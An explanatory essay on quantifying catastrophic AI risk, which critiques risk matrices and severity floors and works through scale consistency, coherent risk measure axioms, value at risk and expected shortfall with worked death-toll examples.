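Britain uses a risk matrix to plan for national emergencies. The UK government guide *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* plots 95 risks and scenarios on a grid of five likelihood bands and five impact bands. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The impact bands run from minor to catastrophic. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, a catastrophic event kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a moderate event as one that causes up to 200 deaths.

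Each entry is a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. This approach suits emergency planners, who must decide how many hospital beds or generators to keep ready. It also means each entry covers one point in a harm distribution and leaves out the most extreme outcomes.

The register assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. A cyberattack with a 3% chance in two years goes in the 1% to 5% band. At the same rate, the chance over five years would be 7.3%, which would put a natural hazard one band higher. Two risks in the same probability band may therefore have different yearly frequencies.

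According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, officials scored the impact of each risk from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the environment, and combined these into one score. The 2026 guide says that the most severe consequences drive the rating, which is closer to the maximum rule in the AI spreadsheet. AI is not on the grid. The government classes it as a *chronic* risk, a slow and continuous challenge, and uses a separate method for such risks, though it considers how AI could worsen acute events such as cyberattacks.

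### What a matrix can rank

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that matrices had spread through fields as different as terrorism analysis and highway construction with little rigorous research into whether they improved decisions. He mathematically compared their colours with a quantitative measure of risk that combines probability and severity. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) restates his three requirements in plain words: every red risk should be larger than every green one, risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as possible, and a small change in probability or severity should not turn a red risk green or a green risk red.

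These conditions rule out many grids. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* proves from the first condition that a red cell can never share an edge with a green cell. If they did share one, a green scenario near the dangerous end of the edge would be riskier than a red scenario near the safe end. The same condition keeps red out of the lowest likelihood band and the lowest severity band. If the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, it contains events so improbable that their expected harm is negligible, however many people they would kill. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this problem by putting nearly impossible events in a separate row. A zero in that row is reasonable, because even a 1 in a trillion chance of killing all eight billion people adds only 0.008 expected deaths.

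A more basic difficulty is that a grid consists of rectangles, while risks of equal size lie along a curve. A 10% chance of 100 deaths, a 1% chance of 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of 10,000 all amount to 10 expected deaths, and no arrangement of rectangular cells follows that curve exactly. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, reports that Cox found matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

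The ranking gets worse when the more severe harms are rarer, as in the running example. Cox showed that choosing at random can then work better than using the matrix, which Eight to Late (2009) describes as "worse than useless". This can happen even in a grid with four cells. Let probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, with each axis split at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. Suppose that every hazard's probability is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity and probability of 0.375 is "low", and its expected harm is 0.141. One with a severity of 0.6 and a probability of 0.15 is "medium", but its expected harm is only 0.09. Under this assumption, every "medium" hazard has a smaller expected harm than every "low" one, so a manager who followed the labels would rank every such pair in the wrong order.

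The AI grid can also assign a higher level to the smaller risk. A 1 in 500 chance of 50,000 deaths (100 expected deaths) is at level 6, while a 1 in 200,000 chance of 400 million deaths (2,000 expected deaths) is at level 5. Giving extra weight to huge catastrophes would not justify this ranking, because the scenario at the lower level would kill 8,000 times as many people and has 20 times as many expected deaths.

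Such reversals are common in practice. JPT reports that most papers in one review of the oil industry coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Talbot still finds matrices useful for keeping a workshop on track, prioritising with some consistency and presenting complicated data at a glance. Those are good reasons to use a matrix in a meeting, but its ranking of risks is still not reliable enough to decide whether to release an AI model.

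### Multiplying scores and adding them

Many organisations number their likelihood and impact bands and multiply the two scores. Suppose likelihood scores of 1 to 5 stand for probabilities of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and impact scores of 1 to 5 stand for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Scenario A scores 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact, while Scenario B scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact.

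| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Sum | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| A, ten times the deaths | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| B, ten times the deaths | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Multiplication ranks A above B, although A's expected harm is a tenth of B's. If both scenarios become ten times deadlier, the ranking reverses, even though B's expected harm is still ten times A's. An analyst who counted deaths in a country with ten times the population, with the same share of people dying, could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which danger to tackle first.

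The flip happens because the scores are logarithms. Each extra point means ten times the probability or ten times the deaths. If *a* is the likelihood score and *b* is the impact score, then

probability = 10^(a − 6), deaths = 10^b, expected deaths = 10^(a + b − 6)

The sum *a* + *b* therefore rises by one whenever expected deaths rise tenfold. If every harm becomes ten times larger, every *b* and every sum rises by one, so the scenarios stay in the same order. The product *ab* rises by *a* instead, so likely scenarios gain more points than unlikely ones.

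Adding the scores removes this error, but the bands are still imprecise. If each band covers a factor of ten, scenarios with the same sum can differ in expected harm by a factor of almost 100. A scenario with a sum of 6 can have lower expected harm than one with a sum of 5, and only a gap of at least two points guarantees that the higher sum means greater expected harm. Sums from separate scenarios also can't be added to get the total risk. Ten scenarios that each have a sum of 7, or 10 expected deaths, have 100 expected deaths in total, which corresponds to a sum of 8, not 70.

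In the AI spreadsheet's grid, the rows for chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 follow the adding rule exactly. If the likelihood levels are numbered from 1 in the bottom row to 8 in the top row, the risk level in those rows is the likelihood level plus the severity level, minus 4. In lower rows, Wisakanto and colleagues give the worst harms up to three extra points. Their severity bands have unequal widths, so a tenfold increase in deaths moves some scenarios up a band but not others. For example, a 5% chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 2 million chance of 5 million deaths are both at risk level 5. With ten times the deaths, the first rises to level 6 and the second stays at 5.

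### The open top band

The highest severity band usually has a lower edge and no upper one. Above that edge it works like a severity floor, because no further increase in harm changes the score. In the five-point example, the top band has to hold everything from 100,000 deaths upwards. For the running example, this gives:

| Deaths | Chance in one year | Likelihood + impact | Expected deaths implied by the sum | Actual expected deaths |
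|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 | 1,000 |

The 100-million-death catastrophe gets the same score as the 100-death accident, although its expected death toll is 1,000 times higher. Adding three more impact bands, each also a factor of ten wide, would raise the catastrophe's score to 9 and rank it first.

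The British register has the same limitation. A future pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure are in the same cell for 2026, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5% to 25%. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. If half of the UK's roughly 69 million people fell ill and 1% of them died, there would be about 345,000 deaths, 345 times the threshold for the catastrophic band. This limitation may be acceptable in a register that mainly helps officials prepare for emergencies, since both events call for extensive preparation. But the register would be a poor guide to how much more to spend on preventing one than the other.

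Wisakanto and colleagues start their top band at 500 million deaths, which is high enough that the problem nearly disappears for deaths. The whole human population is only about 16 times that number, so the top band spans a narrower range than the one below it. Their grid still treats the death of one person in sixteen and human extinction as equally severe, which would trouble anyone who thinks extinction is worse than its death toll alone implies.

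### Ranking harms without measuring them

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing numerical severities with an *ordinal* scale, which ranks harms without specifying how far apart they are. People may agree that a wrongful arrest is worse than an insulting advert without agreeing whether it is ten or a thousand times worse. Vei and colleagues argue that numerical scores are often arbitrary, and they cite evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database rate the severity of the same incident differently. A ranking also avoids unjustified assumptions about the distances between harms and remains usable when nobody has reliable figures.

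The researchers applied the idea to a public collection of AI incidents, using severity judgements from human annotators, and measured how strongly each type of harm concentrated at particular severity levels. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated. The ranking of harm types stayed stable when they added noise to the annotations or changed the severity order. This is good evidence that the method can cope with careless labelling, but weaker evidence that people agree on the order. Another study they cite found annotators divided over whether nearly identical tweets were hate speech or merely offensive, which is a disagreement about which category a harm belongs in, not about the distances between categories.

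Averaging ranks can also reintroduce distances between levels unnoticed. Vei and colleagues compare their measure with the Criticality Index, a measure from cyber risk research that averages the ranks of incidents. Such an average treats the step from the lowest level to the next as equal to the step from the second-highest to the highest. With the AI spreadsheet's severity levels, the difference between 1 death and 20 would count as much as the difference between 3.5 million and 500 million.

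Ranking harms by severity is seldom enough for a decision that involves probabilities. Suppose one AI system has a 10% chance of causing a "severe" harm and another has a 1% chance of causing a "catastrophic" one. The first system has five times the expected harm if a catastrophic harm is twice as bad as a severe one, but the second has 100 times the expected harm if it is a thousand times as bad. Both ratios fit the same ranking and the two exceedance curves cross, so an analyst cannot tell from the ranking alone which system is safer. The analyst also cannot calculate expected harm, add up separate risks, or check a total against a numerical tolerance. A rough ratio would be enough to compare these two systems, because the second has the higher expected harm whenever a catastrophic harm is more than ten times as bad as a severe one.

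## What should stay the same when harms are rescaled

A rule that uses actual numbers instead of ranks can still order risks differently depending on how large the numbers are. For example, multiplying matrix scores reversed a ranking when every scenario became ten times deadlier. Whether such a reversal is a mistake depends on whether the numbers grew because harm was counted in a smaller unit or because more people would die.

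### Changing the unit

An analyst who switches from counting deaths to counting thousands of deaths learns nothing about the world, so the switch should not affect any decision. In the running example, the three harms become 0.1, 10 and 100,000 thousand deaths, and a floor of 50 deaths becomes 0.05 thousand. The chance of reaching the floor is still 1.101%, and expected harm is still 1,011 deaths, now written as 1.011 thousand. Floors, tolerances and matrices all give the same results as before if the analyst converts every limit and band edge.

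Rescaling harms can introduce a limit without anyone recognising it. Suppose a developer wants to stop very large harms from outweighing everything else, and scores each scenario as its probability times log₁₀(1 + harm). System A has a 1% chance of causing 9,000 deaths, and System B has a 0.4% chance of causing 999,000.

| Unit | Score of A | Score of B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of deaths | 0.01 × log₁₀(10) = 0.0100 | 0.004 × log₁₀(1,000) = 0.0120 | B |
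| Deaths | 0.01 × log₁₀(9,001) = 0.0395 | 0.004 × log₁₀(999,001) = 0.0240 | A |

The 1 in the formula stands for a thousand deaths in the first row and one death in the second. Writing the formula as log₁₀(1 + harm/k), with k stated in deaths, makes both units give the same answer. Any other constant that a rule adds to a harm or compares with a harm also needs a unit.

Inflation can gradually cause the same error. If a law sets a fixed floor of $1 billion, ten years of 3% annual inflation reduce the floor to about $744 million in today's money. The law then covers smaller incidents than before, even though legislators never decided to expand it.

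### Making every harm larger

Multiplying every harm by the same factor, while keeping the probabilities and limits fixed, changes the actual risk, so some decisions should change too. If a developer tolerates 1,500 expected deaths a year, the system in the running example is acceptable at 1,011 but unacceptable at 2,022, when every harm doubles. The ranking of two systems, however, might reasonably stay the same. A rule is *scale-consistent* if multiplying all the harms from two systems by the same factor never changes which system it ranks as riskier and never breaks a tie between them.

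Scale consistency is most useful when the scaling factor is unknown. Biologists might be able to estimate how many people an attacker could infect with each AI system's help, but not whether 0.5% or 5% of those people would die. Every death toll is then uncertain by the same factor of ten. A scale-consistent rule ranks the systems in the same order at either fatality rate, so a developer could compare them without knowing which rate is right.

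A severity floor does not have this property. Let System X have a 1% chance of causing 60 deaths and System Y a 0.5% chance of causing 6,000, and set the floor at 50:

| Harm sizes | X: chance of 50 or more deaths | Y: chance of 50 or more deaths | X: expected deaths | Y: expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated (60 and 6,000) | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6 | 30 |
| Halved (30 and 3,000) | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 15 |

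Under the floor, X is twice as bad as Y at the original death tolls, but only Y counts once the tolls are halved. By expected harm, Y is 50 times worse than X in both rows. A 17% fall in every death toll is enough to reverse the floor's ranking, because it takes X from 60 deaths to just under 50, and few estimates of catastrophic harm are accurate to within 17%.

Halving the harms has the same effect as doubling the floor. In symbols, for a floor f and a factor λ,

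P(λX ≥ f) = P(X ≥ f/λ)

A floor would therefore be scale-consistent only if every possible floor put the systems in the same order. That happens when one system's exceedance curve is above the other's at every floor, or when the two curves are identical. The curves of X and Y cross because X is more likely to kill 60 people, while Y is more likely to kill more than 60. Rescaling stretches both curves horizontally by the same factor, so it cannot create or remove a crossing, but it can move one past a fixed floor.

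### Which weights keep the order

Scale consistency leaves very little choice among rules that add up weighted harms. Take Kaplan and Garrick's weighted average, with w as the weight:

I = p₁w(x₁) + p₂w(x₂) + … + pₙw(xₙ), with w(0) = 0

Setting w(0) to zero means that years without harm add nothing to the score. We also assume that w is continuous, so a tiny change in harm never makes the weight jump, and that a larger harm always has a larger weight. The derivation below uses standard mathematics but does not come from a published source.

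John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based expected utility theory on axioms in 1944. Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that if a person's preferences satisfy the classical axioms of rationality, a probability-weighted average of some function represents those preferences. By a standard uniqueness theorem, if the averages of two functions put all gambles in the same order, one function equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant, just as a Fahrenheit temperature is the Celsius temperature times 1.8, plus 32.

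Scoring the rescaled harms with w(x) is the same as scoring the original harms with w(λx). Scale consistency requires these two functions to put all systems in the same order, so by the theorem

w(λx) = a(λ)w(x) + b(λ)

where a(λ) and b(λ) depend on the factor but not on the harm. At x = 0 both weights are zero, so b(λ) must be zero too, which leaves

w(λx) = a(λ)w(x)

For any two harm sizes x and y, we can choose probabilities p and q that make the scores equal, so that p·w(x) = q·w(y). The scores must stay equal when both harms are multiplied by λ, so p·w(λx) = q·w(λy). Dividing the second equation by the first gives w(λx)/w(x) = w(λy)/w(y). For example, if doubling a harm of 10 deaths triples its weight, doubling a harm of 10 million deaths must also triple its weight.

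Next, apply two factors in succession. Multiplying harms by λ and then by μ is the same as multiplying them once by λμ, so

a(λμ) = a(λ)a(μ)

If doubling a harm triples its weight, quadrupling the harm must multiply the weight by 9, and an eightfold increase must multiply it by 27. Multiplying a harm by √2 twice doubles it, so each multiplication by √2 must multiply the weight by √3.

The only continuous, increasing functions with this property are powers, a(λ) = λ^α with α above zero. (Taking logarithms turns the equation into g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t), which mathematicians call Cauchy's equation, and its only continuous solutions are straight lines through zero.) In the tripling example, α is about 1.58, because 2^1.58 is about 3. Finally, setting x = 1 in w(λx) = a(λ)w(x) gives w(λ) = λ^α·w(1). Writing c for the constant w(1), the weight must be

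w(x) = c·x^α

The constant c multiplies every score equally, so the exponent α is the only choice left that affects the order. Any positive exponent keeps the order the same when harms are rescaled by λ, because every score is multiplied by the same λ^α. The logarithmic formula fails this test because it is not a power. Any weight that stops rising at some harm size also fails, including matrix scores, which stop rising in the open top band.

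A rule that gives every harm above zero the same weight also satisfies scale consistency. Its score is the chance that anyone dies, which rescaling cannot change. The derivation excludes this rule only because its weight is not continuous at zero. The rule treats one death and eight billion deaths as equally bad, so scale consistency alone does not guarantee a sensible rule.

### One large harm or many small ones

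The exponent makes an enormous difference to where a safety team would direct its effort. These are the scores in the running example with c = 1:

| Exponent | 1% chance of 100 deaths | 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths | 0.001% chance of 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| α = 2 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 billion |

All three scenarios contribute equally to the total if the team takes the square root of each harm, but if it squares the harms, the two smaller scenarios together contribute only about a millionth of the total and the team could ignore them.

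The exponent α must be 1 if we also require one harm of size nx to count exactly as much as n harms of size x. For example, 1,000 deaths in one disaster would be as bad as 100 deaths in each of ten. This requirement means w(nx) = n·w(x). For a power function, it becomes n^α = n, which is true for n = 10 only if α = 1. The rule is then expected harm multiplied by the constant c.

This splitting requirement determines how harms are weighted without assuming scale consistency. It fixes the weight of ten times a harm, and therefore also of a tenth of it, and the same reasoning covers every fraction. If the weighting is also continuous, weight must be proportional to the size of the harm. Anyone who thinks that each death counts the same, however many others die with it, is therefore already committed to scale consistency. It is a separate requirement only for people who want to give large disasters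 more or less than their proportional weight.

With α = 2, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths scores 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000. Ten separate 1% chances of 100 deaths score 10 × 0.01 × 100² = 1,000, although both cases have 10 expected deaths. Whether large disasters deserve this extra weight is an ethical question that can't be settled by calculation, but the weighting would let a developer cut a disaster's score by 90% by recording its 1,000 deaths as ten incidents of 100.

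When harms are squared, the score also depends on whether the analyst scores each incident or the year's total. For the ten separate chances, scoring each incident gives 1,000. Scoring the yearly total gives 1,090 if the incidents are independent, because two or more will sometimes happen in the same year. It gives 10,000 if a shared cause triggers all ten together.

### The axioms of coherent risk measures

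Some important rules are not weighted averages of this kind. Expected shortfall, for instance, gives a harm a weight that depends on how bad the other possible outcomes are. For financial risk measures in general, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure *coherent* if it has them all. Finance papers usually let X stand for a profit. If X and Y are numbers of deaths instead, the properties are:

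| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every scenario, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A system that never kills more people than another is not riskier |
| Translation | ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m | Adding m certain deaths adds m to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ > 0 | Doubling the deaths in every scenario doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two systems together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

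Researchers also use the axioms outside banking. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) lists them for machine learning, and *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) surveys their use in robot planning and control. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone argue that robotics needs its own axioms to identify which measures of risk are rational.

Monotonicity is hard to dispute, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes vary, violates it. A system certain to kill 100 people has a standard deviation of zero, while one that has a 50% chance of killing 100 and otherwise kills no one has a standard deviation of 50. By this measure the second system would look riskier, even though it never kills more people than the first.

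Positive homogeneity implies scale consistency, but it also requires scores to grow in proportion to harms. When harms grow tenfold, scores with α = 2 keep their order but grow a hundredfold. Taking the square root of the total score makes it grow tenfold instead, and gives the 1% chance of 1,000 deaths a score of 100, the same as 100 certain deaths.

Subadditivity has the most determined defenders. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, imagine a bank with several branches, each holding enough capital for its own risk. A regulator should be able to conclude that the whole bank holds enough, but this may be false if the measure isn't subadditive. They refuse to call such a measure a risk measure, and compare using one to measuring temperature with a barometer. They would consider other sets of axioms, but none that allowed violations of subadditivity.

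If a regulator limits each of ten AI developers to a risk of 100 deaths, and the risk measure is subadditive, the combined risk cannot exceed 1,000 deaths, even if all ten systems fail for the same reason. Measuring risk as the probability of reaching a floor does not give this guarantee. Two systems that are each certain to kill 30 people have no chance of reaching a floor of 50 deaths separately, but together they are certain to pass it. Value at risk, the measure Acerbi and Tasche were criticising, can also violate subadditivity. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) states that expected shortfall satisfies all four axioms.

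### Why translation fits deaths badly

The translation axiom comes from how banks use risk measures. Föllmer and Weber define a position's risk as the money a bank must add to make it acceptable. If the bank has already added $1 million in cash, it needs to add $1 million less. The arithmetic also works for expected deaths, since adding 50 certain deaths to the running example raises the total from 1,011 to 1,061. But a developer can't hold a reserve of lives to set against a catastrophe, so the banks' reason for the axiom doesn't apply.

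No published paper appears to test developers' safety frameworks against these axioms. The closest is probably *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), which tests the axioms on the harm that AI agents cause to the institutions using them. It keeps monotonicity and rejects translation. Nagaraj and Lee argue that safeguards are unlike capital because harms such as leaked data and lost money have no common unit, one kind of safeguard cannot replace another, and some harms are irreversible. For example, repaying a customer from a reserve fund doesn't make stolen data secret again.

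Nagaraj and Lee also simulate a company that adds human review of its agents' actions. The first unit of review reduces a measure of extreme financial loss by $4,056 and the last by $589. If review worked like cash, every unit would have reduced the measure by the same amount. They stress that the figures are illustrative, but diminishing returns from reviewers are plausible.

Even finance researchers do not always keep the translation axiom. Arduca and Munari (2021) drop it in *Risk measures beyond frictionless markets* once they include trading costs and limits on what a bank may hold.

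Dropping it has a consequence for the power rules. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is equivalent to 100 deaths under the square-root version of α = 2. Adding 50 certain deaths gives

√(0.99 × 50² + 0.01 × 1,050²) = √13,500 ≈ 116

The risk rises by 16, not 50. Among the power rules, only α = 1 satisfies translation exactly. A developer who adopted all four axioms because they are standard in finance would therefore rule out every power rule that gives large disasters extra weight, without any ethical argument for doing so. The square-root version satisfies the other three axioms, and a developer who wanted that extra weight could reasonably give up translation.

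### When size itself changes the harm

The main challenge to positive homogeneity also came from finance. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, point out that a very large position may be more than proportionally risky. An investor who owns a few shares can sell them at the market price, but one who owns half the company may not find enough buyers. They therefore replace homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker requirement called *convexity*:

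ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y), for λ between 0 and 1

For λ = 0.5, the left side is the risk of a blend that causes half of X's deaths plus half of Y's in every scenario. Convexity means the blend's risk is at most the average of the two systems' risks. This condition still favors spreading risk, but it doesn't require ten times the harm to be exactly ten times the risk.

Another objection to coherence comes from Föllmer and Weber, who question its implication that a position needing no extra capital remains acceptable at any scale. Suppose an AI system saves 2,000 lives a year for certain but also carries the risks in the running example, so that its expected net effect is to save 989 lives. If its effects were 50 times larger, it would save 100,000 lives for certain but have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 5 billion people. A rule that accepts any system with a positive expected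 net effect must accept both versions, but many people who would accept the first would refuse the second. The objection is weaker against a fixed limit on deaths alone, because a system that uses more than half the limit exceeds it when its harms double.

Föllmer and Schied show why a convex measure can change out of proportion when harms are rescaled. A coherent measure typically takes several plausible sets of probabilities, calculates the expected loss under each, and keeps the worst result. In the running example, experts could not decide between 111 and 1,911 expected deaths, so a coherent measure would give 1,911. A convex measure may first subtract a penalty from less credible estimates. With a penalty of 1,000 deaths on the pessimistic estimate, the result falls to 911. If every harm then doubles, the pessimistic estimate rises to 3,822 but the penalty stays at 1,000, so the result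 roughly triples to 2,822.

An exponential version of their measure makes the dependence more dramatic. For deaths, with a chosen scale of k deaths, it is

ρ(X) = k · ln E[e^(X/k)]

With k at 100 million, the running example scores about 1,729 deaths. With k at 1,000, it scores about 99,988,000, almost the worst case. This measure ranks systems as the weight w(x) = e^(x/k) − 1 does, and because that weight is not a power of x, the measure can't be scale-consistent. A developer using it would have to explain its choice of k, since k could change the score more than years of research into the probabilities.

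Harm to people does depend on some fixed scales, such as hospital capacity. Suppose a city's hospitals can treat 1,000 seriously injured people at once, and that 10% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones die. An attack that injures 800 people kills 80. One that injures 1,600 kills 100 treated patients and 300 untreated ones, so twice the injuries cause five times the deaths. This is a good argument against measuring harm in injuries and assuming that deaths rise in proportion, but a much weaker one against homogeneity in deaths, because an analyst who calculates both death tolls correctly has already accounted for full hospitals.

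Subadditivity also guarantees less when hospitals are overloaded. If two attacks each injure 800 people on the same day, they kill 400 people in total, but an analyst who estimated each attack alone and added the results would get 160. The axiom still holds for the sum X + Y, but the actual combined harm is larger than that sum. A regulator who sets separate limits for separate developers would also have to estimate such interactions.

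Nagaraj and Lee drop positive homogeneity for a similar reason. They argue that risk rises faster than the size of a deployment once human overseers have more to check than they can manage, and once the parts of a system that different agents can damage begin to overlap. This is a persuasive argument that a developer can't estimate the risk of a large deployment by multiplying the risk of a small one. But using ten times as many agents also changes how often things go wrong, so it isn't equivalent to making each harm ten times larger. The argument therefore doesn't show that a rule should reverse its ranking of two systems when their death tolls are multiplied by the same factor.

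The world population limits rescaling in a different way. Multiplying the running example's harms by 100 would make the worst scenario kill 10 billion people, more than the roughly eight billion alive. The power-law derivation still holds, because it works equally well with factors below 1, and harms can always be scaled down. But it is incompatible with the view that killing everyone is worse than the number of deaths implies, because extinction also ends humanity's future.

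Suppose someone gives extinction ten times the weight of its death toll. One system has a 1 in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, and another has a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing four billion. The first scores 80,000 and the second 20,000. If every harm is halved, the first system kills four billion people and scores 4,000, while the second kills two billion and scores 10,000. The order reverses, as it did with the 50-death floor, but here the person can explain that the first system no longer causes extinction and so loses the extra weight.

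### Compulsory demands and value judgements

Every framework has to pass the unit test, because a rule that gives different answers when harm is counted in deaths and in thousands of deaths is wrong, whatever values it reflects. Monotonicity is also required, for nearly the same reason. Nobody trying to prevent deaths can call one system riskier than another if it kills no more people in any scenario.

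Scale consistency is a strong default but not a logical requirement. A developer may depart from it if something important changes at a particular harm size and the developer says what it is. Extinction is one such change. A nation's hospitals filling up might be another, if the harm estimates do not already include the extra deaths. Crossing a floor of 50 deaths is not, because 51 deaths differ from 49 only by two more deaths. Legislators may still need such a floor to decide which incidents a law covers, but that doesn't justify a developer using the probability of crossing the floor to decide which of two systems is safer.

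The splitting requirement and any exponent other than 1 are both value judgements. Developers make such a judgement even if they don't discuss it. For example, a developer that compares systems by expected deaths has decided that each death counts equally.

Whether a rule needs subadditivity depends on its purpose. A regulator that sets separate limits for several developers needs it, because otherwise every developer could comply while the total risk exceeded the sum of the limits. A single developer choosing between two models can do without it. Translation is necessary only if a developer wants to express risk as a number of certain deaths that it can add to and subtract from. A developer loses very little by rejecting it, because there is no reserve of lives to subtract from the risk.

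## Value at risk and expected shortfall in finance and insurance

A developer that uses a severity floor fixes a harm size and estimates the chance of reaching it. Banks and insurers usually fix a probability instead, such as the worst 1% of years, and estimate how large the losses are in those years. Both approaches use the exceedance curve.

Measures that start from a probability avoid the ranking reversals that rescaling causes under a floor. If every harm in the running example becomes ten times larger, the worst 1% of years are still the same years, so any harm size calculated from them also becomes ten times larger. This happens for every system, so their ranking doesn't change.

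### Calculating both measures

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the harm size that outcomes stay at or below with a chosen probability. Let α be the share of cases in the tail, so that α is 1% for a 99% VaR:

VaR(X) = the smallest x for which P(X > x) ≤ α

In the running example, the chance of any deaths is 1.101%, which is more than 1%, so the 99% VaR can't be zero. The chance of more than 100 deaths is only 0.101%, so the 99% VaR is 100. The 99.9% VaR is 10,000, because 0.101% is slightly more than the 0.1% allowed at that level.

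*Expected shortfall* (ES), also known as conditional value at risk, is the average harm in the worst share α of cases. Writing v for the VaR,

ES(X) = [the sum of pᵢxᵢ over scenarios with xᵢ > v, plus v × (α − P(X > v))] / α

The last term fills up the tail. For a 99% ES, the two largest catastrophes account for only 0.101 percentage points of the worst 1%, so the other 0.899 points come from the 100-death accident:

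ES = (0.00001 × 100,000,000 + 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.00899 × 100) / 0.01 ≈ 101,090 deaths

At 99.9%, the tail holds the 100-million-death catastrophe and most of the 10,000-death scenario:

ES = (0.00001 × 100,000,000 + 0.00099 × 10,000) / 0.001 = 1,009,900 deaths

| Confidence level | Share of cases in the tail | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 0 | 40,440 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 101,090 |
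| 99.5% | 0.5% | 100 | 202,080 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,009,900 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 10,000 | 100 million |

If the largest catastrophe killed all eight billion people instead of 100 million, with the same probability, every number in the VaR column would stay the same, but the 99% ES would rise to about 8 million. Acerbi and Tasche describe VaR as the *minimum* loss in the worst cases, and find it strange that financial risk managers ask for that more often than for the average loss in those cases.

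People often define ES more loosely as the average loss beyond the VaR. This definition works for share prices, which can take almost any value, but not for a short list of scenarios. In the running example, averaging all harms of 100 deaths or more gives 91,826 deaths, while averaging only those above 100 gives 1 million. Acerbi and Tasche show that averaging every outcome at or beyond the VaR can break subadditivity when outcomes are discrete, and that the fuller definition avoids this problem. They also prove that ES changes smoothly with the confidence level. In the example, raising the level from 99.89% to 99.9% multiplies the VaR by 100 but increases the ES by only 10%.

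The confidence level determines how ES relates to expected harm and the worst case. When the tail is wider than the total chance of harm, as it is at 97.5%, ES is expected harm divided by α (1,011 / 0.025 = 40,440). So a developer comparing systems that each harm someone in fewer than 2.5% of years would get the same ranking from 97.5% ES as from expected deaths. At 99.999%, ES equals the worst case.

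ES can differ from expected harm when small harms are common. Suppose another system is certain to kill 2,000 people every year. Its expected deaths are about twice those of the running example, but its 99% ES is 2,000, about a fiftieth of the running example's. ES gives extra weight to rare disasters without making the ranking depend on scale. A developer that uses ES must still defend its choice of confidence level, because the ranking can depend on it.

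### How VaR can mislead a safety team

Suppose a change to the system in the running example lowers the chance of 10,000 deaths from 0.1% to 0.09% but raises the chance of 100 million deaths from 0.001% to 0.009%. The chance of more than 100 deaths falls to 0.099%, so the 99.9% VaR falls from 10,000 deaths to 100. But expected deaths rise from 1,011 to 9,010 a year, and the 99.9% ES rises to about 9 million. A team could therefore meet a VaR target with a change that makes the system far more dangerous.

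A limit on VaR also works much like a severity floor, although it uses probability. Requiring a 99% VaR of no more than 50 deaths is the same as allowing at most a 1% chance of more than 50 deaths. SaferAI's template for a risk tolerance is in effect a VaR limit too, because it caps the chance of a given yearly loss. VaR ranks systems in a scale-consistent way, but a developer that uses a VaR limit to accept or reject systems still ignores how far a harm exceeds the limit.

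The VaR of several risks combined can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. For example, if two independent systems each have a 0.7% chance a year of causing 10,000 deaths, each has a 99% VaR of zero, because more than 99% of years pass without harm. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.993² = 1.395%, so the 99% VaR of the pair is 10,000 deaths. A regulator who checked ten such systems separately would find a VaR of zero for each, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 6.8% a year.

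The 99% ES of each system is 0.007 × 10,000 / 0.01 = 7,000 deaths. For the pair, both fail in 0.0049% of years, and the rest of the worst 1% consists of years with one failure:

ES = (0.000049 × 20,000 + 0.009951 × 10,000) / 0.01 ≈ 10,050 deaths

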